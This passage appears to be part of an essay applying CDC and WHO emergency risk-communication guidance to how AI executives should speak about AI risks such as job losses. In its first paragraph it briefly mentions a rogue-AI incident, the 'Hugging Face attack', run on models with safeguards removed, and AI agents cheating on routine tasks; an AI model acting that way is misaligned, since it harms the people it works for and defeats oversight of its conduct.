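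Vivid examples cause a different problem, because they can be atypical. The Hugging Face attack is the best available story about rogue AI, but OpenAI had removed safeguards to test the models' limits, so it isn't typical of how people use AI agents. A typical example would be an agent that cheats on a routine task, which would alarm few people. The rewrite keeps the story and explains the unusual circumstances in the next sentence. With jobs, the vivid example is a clerk whose employer replaces her with AI, but the more typical case in the payroll data is a graduate who doesn't get hired. That is harder to show, and a speaker who mentions only the clerk will lead people to look for the harm in layoffs rather than in hiring.

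Listeners also need an action they can take, but the easy ones have little effect. Asking a representative to support a law takes ten minutes and might achieve nothing. The rewrites include this recommendation without promising that it will work, which is honest but loses some of the persuasive power that health campaigns get from a strong promise.

### What emergency guidance adds

Both rewrites follow much of the advice that public health agencies have published on how to warn people. CDC's *CERC* (2018) gives six principles for crisis and emergency risk communication: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The rewrites leave out empathy. Adding a sentence such as "I know this is worrying if you have just started your career" would fix that.

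CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* warns against too much reassurance and advises speakers to tell people how they will learn more, as the promise of updates does. CDC's training slides suggest that speakers with good news say they are still concerned before reassuring people. An executive could follow that advice in a January update if unemployment hadn't risen.

The World Health Organization's outbreak guidelines, WHO (2005), advise officials to announce a danger early and to admit that early information may change. They also recommend letting prominent critics watch officials make decisions, so that people don't have to rely as much on trust. Outside evaluators inside AI companies could serve the same purpose. When officials have to keep something secret, the guidelines advise them to say that they are withholding information and explain why, which is good advice for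 a company that redacts its risk reports.

The evidence behind such guidance is uneven. A later WHO guideline, completed in 2017, drew on systematic reviews of past emergencies. Its strong recommendation to state what is uncertain rests on moderate-quality evidence, but its panel also made strong recommendations on weak evidence when experience suggested the advice was useful.

Some of the advice would do harm if AI leaders followed it. WHO's 2017 guideline recommends consistent messages from different sources, and CDC lists mixed messages from multiple experts as a pitfall. Consistency makes sense when people need to know whether to boil their water. But experts disagree about AI, and if executives and economists agreed on one message about unemployment, they would hide that disagreement from the public.

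Speed also matters less for these forecasts than in an outbreak, where a day's delay can kill people and the first source people hear often becomes the one they prefer. Amodei could have spent another month adding a probability to his 2025 forecast with little harm. If a swarm were attacking hospitals, he would have a much better reason to hurry, and the emergency guidance would apply almost unchanged.

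The largest difference is who is speaking. The CDC describes risk communication as the work of an expert whom the outcome doesn't directly affect, who is under little time pressure and wants to help people decide. It describes issues management as the work of an organisation that knows a crisis is coming, can choose when to announce it, and wants to explain and persuade. AI executives are in that organisation's position, but the public needs risk communication from them.

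That also makes trust a poor main goal for him. In 2005, WHO called building, maintaining or restoring trust the "overriding goal" of outbreak communication, and its *Communicating uncertainty in health emergencies* (2025) still opens with that line. A health agency can reasonably want trust because people need to follow its instructions. But an executive with the same goal would have a reason to hide his doubts and his share sale. He should aim to be easy to check, even if that makes some people trust him less.

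The CDC also wants speakers to keep "outrage", meaning fear and anger, in proportion to the hazard. This rule works for a flood whose depth engineers can estimate. But people disagree about how large the hazard from AI is, so a critic and a supporter of Amodei could both accept the rule and still disagree about whether he had broken it.

The CDC's advice to draft messages before an emergency and test them on the people who will hear them applies to AI companies unchanged. Nobody has tested the two rewrites, but an AI company could do so cheaply. With 400 people reading the original statement and 400 reading the new one, it could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in what they understood, whether they trusted the speaker and what they planned to do.
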